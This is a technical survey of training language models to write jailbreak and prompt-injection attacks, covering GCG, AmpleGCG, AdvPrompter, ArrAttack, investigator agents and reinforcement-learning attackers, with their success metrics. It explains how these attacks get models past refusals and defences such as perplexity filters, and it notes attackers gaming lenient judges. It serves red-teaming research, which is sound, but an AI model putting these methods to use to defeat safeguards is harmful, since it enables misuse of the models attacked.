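# Language models that write jailbreak prompts: one attacker per target model or one for all

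## What a jailbreak-writing model is and how its success is measured

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, which is slow and covers only what the writers think of. Researchers now also train language models to write jailbreaks in bulk, so that developers can measure how often they succeed and fix the weaknesses before others exploit them. Testing a system by attacking it is called red teaming.

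The builders of a jailbreak-writing model can train it against a single chat model, hoping it will find that model's particular weaknesses. They can train it once and use it on many models, including some that did not exist during training. Or they can train one attacker for many models and give it information about whichever one it is attacking. New chat models appear every few months, so it matters a good deal whether each one needs its own attacker.

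### One attempt, from request to score

Every test involves an attacker model, which writes the attack prompts; a target model, which receives them; and a judge, which decides whether an attack worked. Some papers call the target model the victim or the defender.

An attempt starts from a test case: a plainly worded request, usually from a benchmark list, that the target would normally refuse. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to obtain the same help, and the target replies to that prompt. The judge marks the reply 1 for success or 0 for failure by comparing it with the original request, ignoring the attacker's prompt. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, explains that rewriting can change the text of a request so much that the prompt no longer shows the original aim. A friendly reply therefore counts as a failure if it lacks the help sought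 in the original request.

During training, the mark serves as the attacker's reward. During evaluation, researchers combine the marks into an attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because an ASR is normally the share of *goals* the attacker reached, however many attacks it made for each. They also count the target's settings as part of the test, including the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) and the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words). When the settings allow some randomness, the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time, so each case has a probability of success. The judge can be a person, a keyword search, a trained classifier or another language model, and all of these make mistakes.

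### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Much of the strongest recent work on trained attackers concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, to divert the model from the user's task. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is usually the victim here, and the planted task may look ordinary, such as uploading a file or changing a price.

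NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack. In what it calls "indirect prompt injection", the attacker must instead alter an outside source that the model will take in. NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The terms are still used loosely. NIST itself describes an attacker "injecting" a jailbreak to override a system prompt, and the programmer Willison (2024) complained that he constantly saw people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

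The judge checks whether the reply contains the forbidden help when scoring a jailbreak, and whether the target model carried out the planted task when scoring an injection. A 40% success rate at one therefore can't be used to estimate the success rate at the other, even for the same target.

### What the attacker can see

White-box access means the attacker's builders have the target's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Black-box access means they can only send inputs and read outputs, as any paying customer can. Some interfaces fall in between and also reveal the probabilities of the words the model might choose.

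Most attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues need only black-box access. An attacker model that learns from success and failure can also work with black-box access, since the only feedback it needs is the judge's score. Access during training can differ from access during the attack. For example, a team can use white-box access to an open model to prepare an attack on a closed one. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack developed on another model a transfer attack, and one developed on the target itself a direct attack.

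### From red teaming with language models to trained attackers

The arrangement of attacker, target and judge goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The team had one copy of Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters, write questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, while a smaller classifier flagged offensive replies. Offensive language is a looser test than getting a model past a refusal. Before any further training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive replies. The team then tried showing the attacker its earlier successes, training it to imitate them, and reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but it also made the questions much less varied, and 78% of those from the most successful version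 contained the same word.

A year later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses no attacker model. GCG searches for a suffix, a string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), to append to a request. It minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the target opens its reply by agreeing to help. Tokens can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so at each step GCG uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would lower the loss, shortlists 256 candidates for every position, draws 512 single swaps at random from the shortlists, computes the true loss for each and keeps the best. The search runs for 500 steps and needs white-box access. Both works have been superseded, though later papers still borrow from them. Trained attackers have replaced the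 slow search for each prompt because most of their computation happens once, in training, and they can then write new prompts quickly. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports 122 hours for separate GCG searches on 100 requests, and about six minutes for a trained generator to write 200 suffixes for each of them.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Papers in this field use the word "universal" for three different properties:

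- **One prompt for many requests.** Zou and colleagues had GCG add up the losses from 25 requests and search for a single suffix that served them all. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, that one suffix then worked on 84% of 100 new requests. This is a jailbreak result.
- **One generator for many requests.** The generator writes a fresh prompt for each request, including requests absent from its training. AmpleGCG is universal in this sense.
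- **One attacker for many targets.** OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an internal attacker model that its makers used mainly for prompt injection, trained against a whole collection of defending models at once.

None of these properties guarantees another. A suffix can work on every request but fail on every model except the one used to produce it, and a generator that handles any request may still be fitted to a single target. "Shared attacker" is a less ambiguous name for one attacker model meant to work against many targets.

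### What each kind of attacker maximises

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, write down the goal of a target-specific attacker, one that trains against a single target. Their experiments concern prompt injection, but the formula fits jailbreaks equally well:

$$J_M(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid z)}\big[\,r_M(z,p)\,\big]$$

Here $M$ is the fixed target, $D$ is the collection of test cases, and $z$ is one of those cases; for a jailbreak, $z$ is the request. The attacker model $\pi_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, takes $z$ and writes a prompt $p$. The reward $r_M(z,p)$ is 1 if the attack works on $M$ and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts $\phi$ to maximize the average reward, which is the success rate of a single attempt because each reward is 0 or 1.

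A shared attacker has a set of targets $\mathcal{M}$ to deal with, and its builders must decide what doing well across the set means. They can maximise the average, or they can maximise the result on whichever target resists best:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[J_M(\phi)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\phi\; \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}} J_M(\phi)$$

Ranking attackers by their average success rate across target models can give a different winner than ranking them by their worst case. Suppose one attacker succeeds 90% of the time on a weak target and 10% on a strong one, while another succeeds 45% and 40% of the time. The first has the higher average, 50% to 42.5%, but the second has the better worst case, 40% to 10%. A developer whose newest model is also its most robust would probably care more about the worst case.

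In both versions the attacker sees the request and nothing else, so it writes from the same repertoire whatever it faces. A target-conditioned attacker also receives some information $c_M$ about the target, perhaps a description or a sample of its past replies:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid z,\,c_M)}\big[\,r_M(z,p)\,\big]$$

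Yin and colleagues' attacker uses one fixed template for every target, so it is not of this kind. GPT-Red is harder to classify because it collects information about the target as it sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again.

The quantity that decides between one attacker per model and one for all is the specialisation gap. Write $\phi_M$ for an attacker trained on $M$ alone and $\phi_{\text{sh}}$ for a shared one:

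$$G(M)=J_M(\phi_M)-J_M(\phi_{\text{sh}})$$

Both attackers must have the same test cases and the same budget, at minimum the same number of attempts per case. A gap of 20 points in success rate would strongly support training a new attacker for each release, while a gap near zero would make that a waste.

With perfect training, the gap could never be negative on the training cases, because a target-specific attacker can behave exactly as the shared one does, so its best score on $M$ is at least as high. Similarly, a conditioned attacker could do no worse on average than a shared one, because it can ignore $c_M$, and it could match a set of specialists if $c_M$ fully identifies the target. Real training is far from perfect. If a target is so robust that all the attacker's early attempts fail, every reward is zero and the attacker learns nothing, as Yin and colleagues saw when they trained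 directly against strong targets. A real specialist can therefore score lower than a shared attacker, so the gap has to be measured by experiment.

### One attempt or ten

Researchers often allow several attempts per case. ASR@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and ASR@10 counts a case as a success if any of ten attempts works. For a single case with success probability $p$, and independent attempts, the arithmetic is short. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

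$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Yin and colleagues measured an ASR@1 of 18.3% and an ASR@10 of 45.0% for a prompt-injection attacker. If every case were equally hard, ten attempts would all fail with probability $0.817^{10}$, or about 13%, and ASR@10 would be about 87%.

The shortfall arises because successes are concentrated in the easier cases. If half the cases were hopeless and the attacker succeeded on the other half 36.6% of the time, ASR@1 would still be 18.3%. Ten attempts would succeed on nearly all of the easier half and none of the rest, giving an ASR@10 of about 49%. Real cases don't divide this cleanly, but for a given average success rate, any unevenness between cases lowers ASR@10. Difficulty also varies within a single type of task. On the benchmark's GitHub tasks alone, ASR@1 was 29.2%, which would imply an ASR@10 of about 97% if those tasks were equally hard, but the measured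 ASR@10 was 58.3%.

Jailbreaks show the same pattern over much longer runs. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed repeated attempts to jailbreak several chat models with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. On most of the models, the average over requests improved much more slowly, following a power law in which $-\log(\text{ASR@}k)$ fell roughly as $ak^{-b}$, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depended on the model. They proved that such a curve appears when enough requests have single-attempt success rates very close to zero, and (under mild conditions) only then. Llama 3 8B was an exception consistent with this explanation, since every request eventually succeeded against it and none remained to slow the average. *Escaping Alignment*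 (2026) also considers variation between different random alterations of the same request.

Calculating ASR@10 from ASR@1 requires knowing how difficulty varies between cases, and the two metrics can rank attackers in opposite orders. For example, a narrow attacker might always succeed on 20% of cases and never on the others, while a broad attacker has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at every case. The narrow attacker leads by 20% to 10% on a single attempt. Over ten attempts it stays at 20%, while the broad attacker reaches 65%. If the narrow attacker were the specialist and the broad one the shared attacker, the specialisation gap would be plus 10 points at one attempt and minus 45 at ten. This is a practical risk because the objective $J_M$ rewards only single-attempt success, so it does not encourage varied prompts once an attacker has found a pattern that works. Perez and colleagues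 found this when their attacker kept reusing one word.

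## Generators trained on collections of successful prompts

The simplest way to train an attacker model is by imitation. Researchers run a slow search against a target, keep the prompts that worked, and fine-tune a language model to write such a prompt when it sees the request. If $S_M$ is the collection of requests $z$ paired with prompts $p$ that worked on target $M$, training solves

$$\max_\phi \sum_{(z,p)\in S_M}\log \pi_\phi(p\mid z),\qquad S_M=\{(z,p): r_M(z,p)=1\}$$

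Once the collection exists, researchers can train the generator without the target model, so what the generator learns about the target depends entirely on which prompts they kept. Unlike maximising the success rate $J_M$, this objective also encourages variety, because the generator must give some probability to every prompt in the collection.

The targets behind the data therefore decide what kind of attacker comes out. Prompts that worked on one model produce a target-specific attacker. For a shared attacker, the builders can keep only prompts that beat every model in a set $\mathcal{M}$:

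$$S_{\mathcal M}=\{(z,p): r_M(z,p)=1\ \text{for every}\ M\in\mathcal M\}$$

Nothing else in the training has to change. The stricter filter leaves less training data, because some requests have no prompt that jailbreaks every model. All the attack results in this section concern jailbreaks.

### AmpleGCG and the suffixes that GCG threw away

AmpleGCG, from 2024, follows this recipe closely, though later work has overtaken it. Liao and Sun started from a flaw in GCG, whose gradient-guided search returns the suffix with the lowest loss even though that suffix often fails on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The loss scores each word of the agreeable opening as if the target had already produced the earlier ones, so a suffix can score well overall while the first word stays unlikely. The target then opens its actual reply with a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from that.

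GCG's search discarded many suffixes that worked despite their higher losses. On 30 requests, testing every candidate instead of only the lowest-loss one raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 20% to 77%. This compares one attempt with many thousands, so it mainly shows how many working suffixes GCG discarded, about 12,000 distinct ones for each request it broke.

To collect training data, Liao and Sun ran the search on 445 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests released with GCG. They counted a suffix as successful only if the reply contained no listed refusal phrases and a classifier judged it harmful. No suffix worked on Llama-2 for 127 requests. The other 318 had working suffixes for both Llama-2 and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output, and became the training requests for both targets. Suffixes from the same search step differ by only one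 token, so Liao and Sun chose up to 200 suffixes per request from across 100 bands of loss. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on the 58,111 pairs of requests and suffixes.

The generator got Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with 83% of 100 new requests using 50 samples per request, and with 99% using 200. The test set included 56 of the requests on which the search had failed, and the generator succeeded on 96% of those with 100 samples each. Most of this success seems to come from sharing suffixes between requests. A pool of 257 suffixes that GCG had optimised for many requests at once succeeded on 80% of the same 56.

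The 99% figure also depends on lenient judging. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) remeasured it by requiring a second, stricter classifier to agree with the first, and got 90%.

### One source model or several

Liao and Sun also tested whether each generator transferred, without further training, to target models absent from its data. With 100 samples per request, the generator trained on Llama-2 data succeeded on 57% of requests against Vicuna-7B and 87% against Mistral-7B-Instruct. The generator trained on Vicuna data reached 92% on Mistral but 0% on Llama-2. They suspect that the difference comes from safety training, since Vicuna had only light fine-tuning while Meta put Llama-2 through repeated red teaming.

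They then trained a generator only on suffixes that beat both Llama-2 and Vicuna, which reduced the data to 186 requests and 17,950 pairs. With 100 samples, its success rate was 99% on Vicuna and 94% on Mistral, and their average for the three models implies about 99% on Llama-2. They think this shows the potential for a single generator that works on any model.

The evidence for that is thin. Vicuna's rise from 57% to 99% is expected after adding Vicuna to the training data. On Mistral, the only model new to this generator, it beat the Vicuna-trained one by just two percentage points. The Llama-2 result is more interesting because the specialist had scored 93% with the same number of samples, which makes the specialisation gap about minus six points. A difference of six requests in a hundred could partly be luck, but covering two models clearly didn't make the shared generator much worse,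 even with less than a third of the data.

To attack closed models, Liao and Sun trained their generator on suffixes that had worked against all four of the open models they used, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco. Only 140 requests had such suffixes. With 200 samples and no added prefix, the generator succeeded on 92% of 50 test requests against GPT-3.5-0125, 74% against an older version of GPT-3.5, and 6% against GPT-4. Doubling the samples raised the GPT-4 figure to 12%, or six requests. The four open models were closely related, since Vicuna and Guanaco are both fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama.

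More and cleaner data helped a little. Kumar and colleagues trained a generator on about 100 times as many suffixes, filtered with the stricter classifier, and it also reached 12% on GPT-4, but with only 200 samples. A generator of the same design, trained on Llama-2, succeeded on 95% of the test requests against that model under the two-judge standard. The team then retrained Llama-2 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Against this version, the generator succeeded on none of the 100 test requests and on 10 of the 520 in the whole of AdvBench.

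### AdvPrompter: searching and fine-tuning in turns

GCG's suffixes are gibberish, so a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, catches them easily. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a generator to write readable suffixes. They also replaced the single long search with many short ones that the generator itself guides. Each round has two steps:

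1. **Search.** The generator proposes 48 candidates for the next token of a suffix. The algorithm scores them by how likely they make the target to agree, with a penalty for unnatural text, and carries four partial suffixes forward until they reach full length.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The generator trains on the best suffixes found so far, so it makes better proposals in the next search.

The part of the score that concerns the target is a weighted loss over the words $y_1, y_2, \dots$ of the desired opening:

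$$-\sum_t \frac{1}{t}\,\log P_M(y_t\mid z,p,y_{<t})$$

The factor $1/t$ gives the first word the most weight, which addresses the weakness that Liao and Sun found in GCG's loss. Computing the score requires the target's output probabilities but no gradients. A suffix that lowers the loss without succeeding can still enter the training data, so the generator can start learning before any suffix succeeds.

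Each AdvPrompter is trained to attack one target model. Training takes about 16 hours on two GPUs for a target with 7 billion parameters, after which the generator writes a prompt in a second or two. On new requests, ASR@10 was 87.5% against Vicuna-7B and 96.1% against Mistral, but only 7.7% against Llama-2. When Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B before training it on Llama-2, ASR@10 on Llama-2 rose to 46.1%. The same warm start made almost no difference on Vicuna-7B. Suffixes found against another model seem to help most when a new generator would otherwise find few successful prompts to learn from.

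The team tested attacker transfer by training a generator on Vicuna-13B and having it write new prompts for other models. Even with a single attempt, it beat two older search methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama-2 remained the hardest target. The older methods were at a disadvantage because each reused one fixed suffix for every request, while the generator could adapt its suffix to the request.

### ProAdvPrompter's template and filter

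AdvPrompter often learned to append innocent words that changed the meaning of the request. The target then helped with something harmless, but a keyword-based judge recorded a success, which inflated the scores. Paulus and colleagues noticed such cases themselves, and when they switched to a judge based on GPT-4, ASR@10 on Vicuna-7B fell from 87.5% to 72.8%.

*ProAdvPrompter* (Di, He and colleagues, 2025) puts every request inside a fixed, hand-written template that specifies the desired reply, which makes the suffix less likely to change the subject. It also shortens the token-by-token search and adds a second stage, in which the generator writes whole suffixes, the target answers, and only the successes go into the training data. A filter then removes requests that already have more than five or six successful suffixes. The generator trains on the remaining pairs, about 100 from the harder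 requests, before the next round. On Llama-3-8B, this small set gave better results than training on every success.

ProAdvPrompter's ASR@10 on new requests was 99% against both Llama-2 and Llama-3-8B, compared with 46% and 47% for the best AdvPrompter versions. These figures come from keyword matching, but ASR@10 on the Llama-2 training requests was still about 94% under a stricter classifier. By the same stricter measure, the first round of the second stage alone had raised it from 53% to 83%.

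Because the template came from earlier jailbreak research, Di and colleagues tested it alone. It succeeded about 1% of the time on the two Llama models and nearly 100% of the time on Vicuna and Mistral, so tests on the latter two would have shown almost nothing about the trained generator.

The team trained a separate generator for each Llama model and tested it on new requests, but reported no tests on models it wasn't trained to attack. The results are therefore strong evidence about generators built for a single target, but they don't show whether those generators transfer to other models. The generator also got past only a narrow range of defences. On 27 requests against Llama-2, it kept an 89% success rate behind a perplexity filter that reduced AmpleGCG's success rate to zero. Against SmoothLLM, which randomly alters several copies of a prompt and combines the replies, it succeeded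 on one request.

### Predicting which prompts survive defences

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model Transfer to All*, designed their attack, ArrAttack, with such defences in mind. They first searched for fluent rewordings of each request. A paraphrasing model wrote ten versions at a time, and other models checked whether each version stayed close to the original meaning and whether the target's reply was harmful. The best five versions went on to the next round, for up to 30 rounds.

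To find out which successful prompts were robust, the team next made 20 randomly altered copies of each and counted how many still worked on Llama-2. They discarded prompts with middling counts, labelled the rest as robust or fragile, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to predict the label from the prompt's text alone. This judgment model can screen a prompt without running it against any defended target. The team then repeated the search with the model as an extra filter and trained generators on the prompts that passed.

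Despite its title, the paper uses a separate attacker for each of its targets, Llama-2, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The attackers share a judgment model, which was trained using one defence on one target. Adding this model to the search raised the success rate in all 12 combinations of four defences and three targets. For example, against Guanaco behind a defence that paraphrases incoming prompts, the rate rose from 46% to 82%. The properties that help a prompt withstand defences apparently vary less between targets than those that let it jailbreak a model at all.

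The full ArrAttack method averaged a 58% success rate across six defences on the three models, compared with 11% for AmpleGCG. It was allowed up to 200 attempts per request on Llama-2 and up to 50 on the other two models. With GPT-4 as the judge, its average dropped to about 43%.

To test prompt transfer, Li and colleagues replayed 50 prompts that had succeeded on Llama-2. To test attacker transfer, they let the generator trained on Llama-2 write up to 200 new prompts per request for each new target.

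| Test | New target | ArrAttack | AmpleGCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed prompts | Vicuna-13B | 84% | 6% |
| Replayed prompts | GPT-4 | 74% | 0% |
| Replayed prompts | Claude 3 | 40% | 0% |
| New prompts, up to 200 | Vicuna-13B | over 90% | under 80% |
| New prompts, up to 200 | GPT-3.5 | about 90% within 25 attempts | about 90% within 25 attempts |

On GPT-4, AmpleGCG succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests even with 200 new prompts for each, while ArrAttack succeeded on far more. ArrAttack's fluent rewordings therefore transferred to other companies' models much better than AmpleGCG's gibberish. AmpleGCG's two results on Vicuna-13B also depended heavily on the test. Its old prompts almost never worked there, but the generator could still produce new ones that did if it had enough attempts.

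### Investigator models

The generators described so far take a request as input. An investigator model instead takes a behaviour researchers want to see, such as a particular reply, and writes prompts likely to produce it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* to jailbreak models and to draw out false statements and strange behaviour.

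The first training data can be collected without a search. The team took prompts from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, recorded the target's replies, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. Every prompt in the data is a success because it produced the reply it is paired with.

This first step teaches the investigator to write prompts on the right subject, but they don't reliably get the desired reply. The team therefore had it write several prompts for each harmful reply and compared them by how probable they made that reply. It then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to favour the better prompts. For a desired reply $y$, the quantity to maximise is

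$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\log P_M(y\mid p)+\beta_2\log P_M(p)-\beta_1\log \pi_\phi(p\mid y)\big]$$

The first term rewards prompts that make the reply likely, the second rewards natural text, and the third rewards variety. When both weights are 1, Bayes' rule turns the expression into

$$\log P_M(y)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,P_M(\cdot\mid y)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match. The best possible investigator would therefore reproduce $P_M(p\mid y)$, the distribution of prompts that could have led to the reply. It would write each kind of prompt in proportion to how plausibly it explains the reply.

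Real training only approximates this, and DPO alone tends to collapse onto one strategy. To counter that, the team added further rounds, based on the Frank–Wolfe optimisation algorithm, that penalise prompts the earlier rounds had made likely. On 50 AdvBench requests against Llama-3.1 8B, taking the best of 25 prompts, the investigator succeeded 42% of the time after the first step and 98% after DPO. Combining the investigators from four rounds kept the rate at 98% and raised the entropy of the prompts, a measure of their variety, from 0.30 to 2.08.

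Li and colleagues trained these investigators against Llama-3.1 8B alone, then tried the DPO version's attacks on other models. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time on the much larger Llama-3.3 70B and 26% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 16% when the attack was in the user's message and 28% when it was in the system prompt. The judge was known to produce some false positives.

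The real conversations used in the first step may have included jailbreaks written by people, so the team repeated the experiment with entirely synthetic conversations. The investigator still succeeded on every request against Llama-3.1 8B and on 88% against the 70B model. Its success rate fell to zero on Claude, and on GPT-4o it fell to 8% when attacking through the user's message and zero through the system prompt. Much of its earlier success against other companies' models may therefore have come from human jailbreaks in the data rather than from what it learned by attacking Llama.

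### Retests on newer models

AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter have both been retested on models newer than their original targets, although those models date from 2024. Kumar and colleagues, a team that includes both of AmpleGCG's creators, tested the version trained on four open models. With 200 samples per request, it succeeded on 16% of 50 requests against GPT-4o and 20% against GPT-4o mini, compared with more than 90% against GPT-3.5. The team's improved version did only slightly better, at 18% and 24%, and AdvPrompter reached 4% on each. Di and colleagues measured 47% for AdvPrompter on Llama-3-8B, but with a generator newly trained against that model, so their result retests the method and not how well its prompts transfer to other models.

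The papers on AmpleGCG, AmpleGCG-Plus, AdvPrompter, ProAdvPrompter, ArrAttack and investigator models report no results on target models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest targets are Llama-3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024 and both used in the investigator experiments. AmpleGCG's success rate was much lower on GPT-4o mini than on GPT-3.5, so high success rates on older models are a poor guide to how well these generators would work against current ones.

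## Attackers trained by trial and error against one model

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning doesn't need a collection of successful prompts before training can start. The attacker writes prompts, tries them on the target, and becomes more likely to write the kind that worked. In the simplest version, all the feedback comes from one fixed model, so it is the most direct way to build a target-specific attacker.

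### From eight prompts to one update

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained jailbreak attackers at Microsoft against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that stayed fixed throughout. The attackers were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A round of training goes like this:

1. The attacker takes one request and writes $K$ different prompts for it.
2. The target replies to each prompt.
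3. The judge scores the replies, which gives the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker's parameters, so that prompts that scored above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives every prompt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

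$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},\qquad \bar r=\frac1K\sum_{j} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Suppose the attacker writes eight prompts and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful prompt has an advantage of $0.875/0.33\approx 2.65$ and each failure has one of about $-0.38$. The parameters then move roughly in the direction

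$$\frac1K\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(p_i\mid z)$$

This is the imitation objective with a weight on each prompt. The update makes the one successful prompt much more likely and each of the seven failures slightly less likely. Had four of the eight succeeded, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a rare success gets a larger weight than a common one. Bullwinkel and colleagues also limit how far a single update can change the attacker, and they penalise it for drifting from its starting model.

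When the attacker holds a conversation with the target, its trainers have to decide which messages to credit for a success. Bullwinkel and colleagues score every turn separately. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the whole conversation one reward, based on the largest value of $s_t/t$, where $s_t$ is the judge's score for turn $t$. A success in the fifth turn therefore gets a fifth of the credit that it would get in the first.

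*Red-TTT* (2026) specialises the attacker further by training it during the attack, for one request and one target. It updates the attacker after each round of attempts. The early updates resemble GRPO's, and the later ones increasingly favour the few best prompts.

### When no prompt works

If all eight prompts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation is zero and the advantage is undefined. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case, so the attacker learns nothing from the group.

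Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it has at least one success and at least one failure. If a single prompt succeeds with probability $s$, and each reward is simply 0 or 1, the chance that a group of $K$ is informative is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

With eight prompts per group, the chance that a group is useful is about 57% when $s=0.1$ and about 0.8% when $s=0.001$. The attacker therefore gets one useful group for about every 14 prompts in the first case and every 1,000 in the second. Using larger groups is an inefficient fix, since getting back to 57% would take about 840 prompts per group.

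Against strong prompt-injection targets, $s$ can fall very low. Yin and colleagues tried training an attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, two OpenAI models from 2026, using PISmith, an algorithm designed to learn from scarce successes. The attacker succeeded on none of 560 test cases, with ten attempts at each. Yin and colleagues restored the training signal by training on a sequence of increasingly robust targets.

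Graded rewards can also provide some signal. The judge that Bullwinkel and colleagues used scores replies between 0 and 1 on how relevant, harmful and detailed they are, so two failures can earn different scores. A second reward scores the attacker's prompt directly, for instance on whether it keeps to the original request. But GRPO magnifies small differences. If one prompt scores 0.02 and seven score 0.01, they get the same advantages as one clear success and seven clear failures would, even if the difference is only noise in the judge's scores.

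Picking the weakest available target would be a mistake, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because training against a relatively strong model produced attacks that worked better on unseen models. The best training target seems to be one that resists most attempts but not all.

### Collapse onto one kind of attack

Once a pattern works, the update makes it more likely, so it takes up more of the next group. The objective $J_M$ doesn't reward variety, so it doesn't prevent this narrowing.

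In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an attacker against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Of 1,024 prompts the attacker wrote, 92% succeeded, but when the team grouped the successful ones by similarity, they found only three distinct attacks.

In their experiment, the attacker made up its own harmful requests, and any reply that a classifier flagged as toxic counted as a success, which is a looser test than jailbreaking a given request. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an older study, used the same kind of test and shows how collapse affects transfer. The team trained an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, using a basic algorithm called REINFORCE. The attacker succeeded with 98% of its prompts, but nearly all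 of them were identical. When the team tried its prompts on ten other models, they worked 91% of the time on Mistral-7B and never on the other nine. One of those nine was Gemma-1.1-2b-it, an updated version of the model the attacker had trained on, so an attacker this narrow would need retraining after every release.

One well-known way to fix this, adding a reward for novelty, has performed poorly. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it produced no successes against Gemma-2b-it. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, it lowered the success rate to 37% and still found only about four distinct attacks.

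### Generated goals and rewards for variety

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, splits the task into two steps. A language model first generates thousands of varied goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker then learns to achieve whichever goal it is given. A single trick rarely works for every goal, so the attacker should be less likely to collapse into repeating one.

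The attacker could still learn to phrase every attack the same way, so the team had it write several in a row for each goal and rewarded it for changing its style. To measure style, they turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and removed the part that reflected the goal. They then compared what was left with the attacker's earlier attempts. The full reward is a product:

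$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{style}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

The second factor keeps the first attack close to an example supplied with the goal, and the last discourages padding. Because the factors multiply, the attacker can't make up for a very low score on one with a high score on another.

Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, separately for jailbreaks and for prompt injection. Higher style diversity means more varied attacks.

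| Training | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style diversity | Injection success | Injection style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.67 | 2% | 0.78 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.05 | not tested | not tested |
| Generated goals | 89% | 0.31 | 32% | 0.56 |
| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.62 |

The jailbreak figures count any reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, whether or not it served the goal, which makes the trade of some success for much more variety look better than it was. Judged by the goals' own tests, the jailbreak success rate was 15% with generated goals alone and 3% for the versions that made several attempts. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the classifier regardless of the goal it was given. The prompt injection figures are lower but more trustworthy, because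 the goal's own test was the only measure of success there.

Collapse, in which an attacker loses variety, is still an unsolved problem for GRPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it happened when they trained the attacker and target together, and that two recent techniques meant to prevent it did not help.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) change the goal of training itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the prompt with the highest reward, while a GFlowNet tries to produce every prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

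$$\pi_\phi(p)=\frac{R(p)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{p'}R(p')$$

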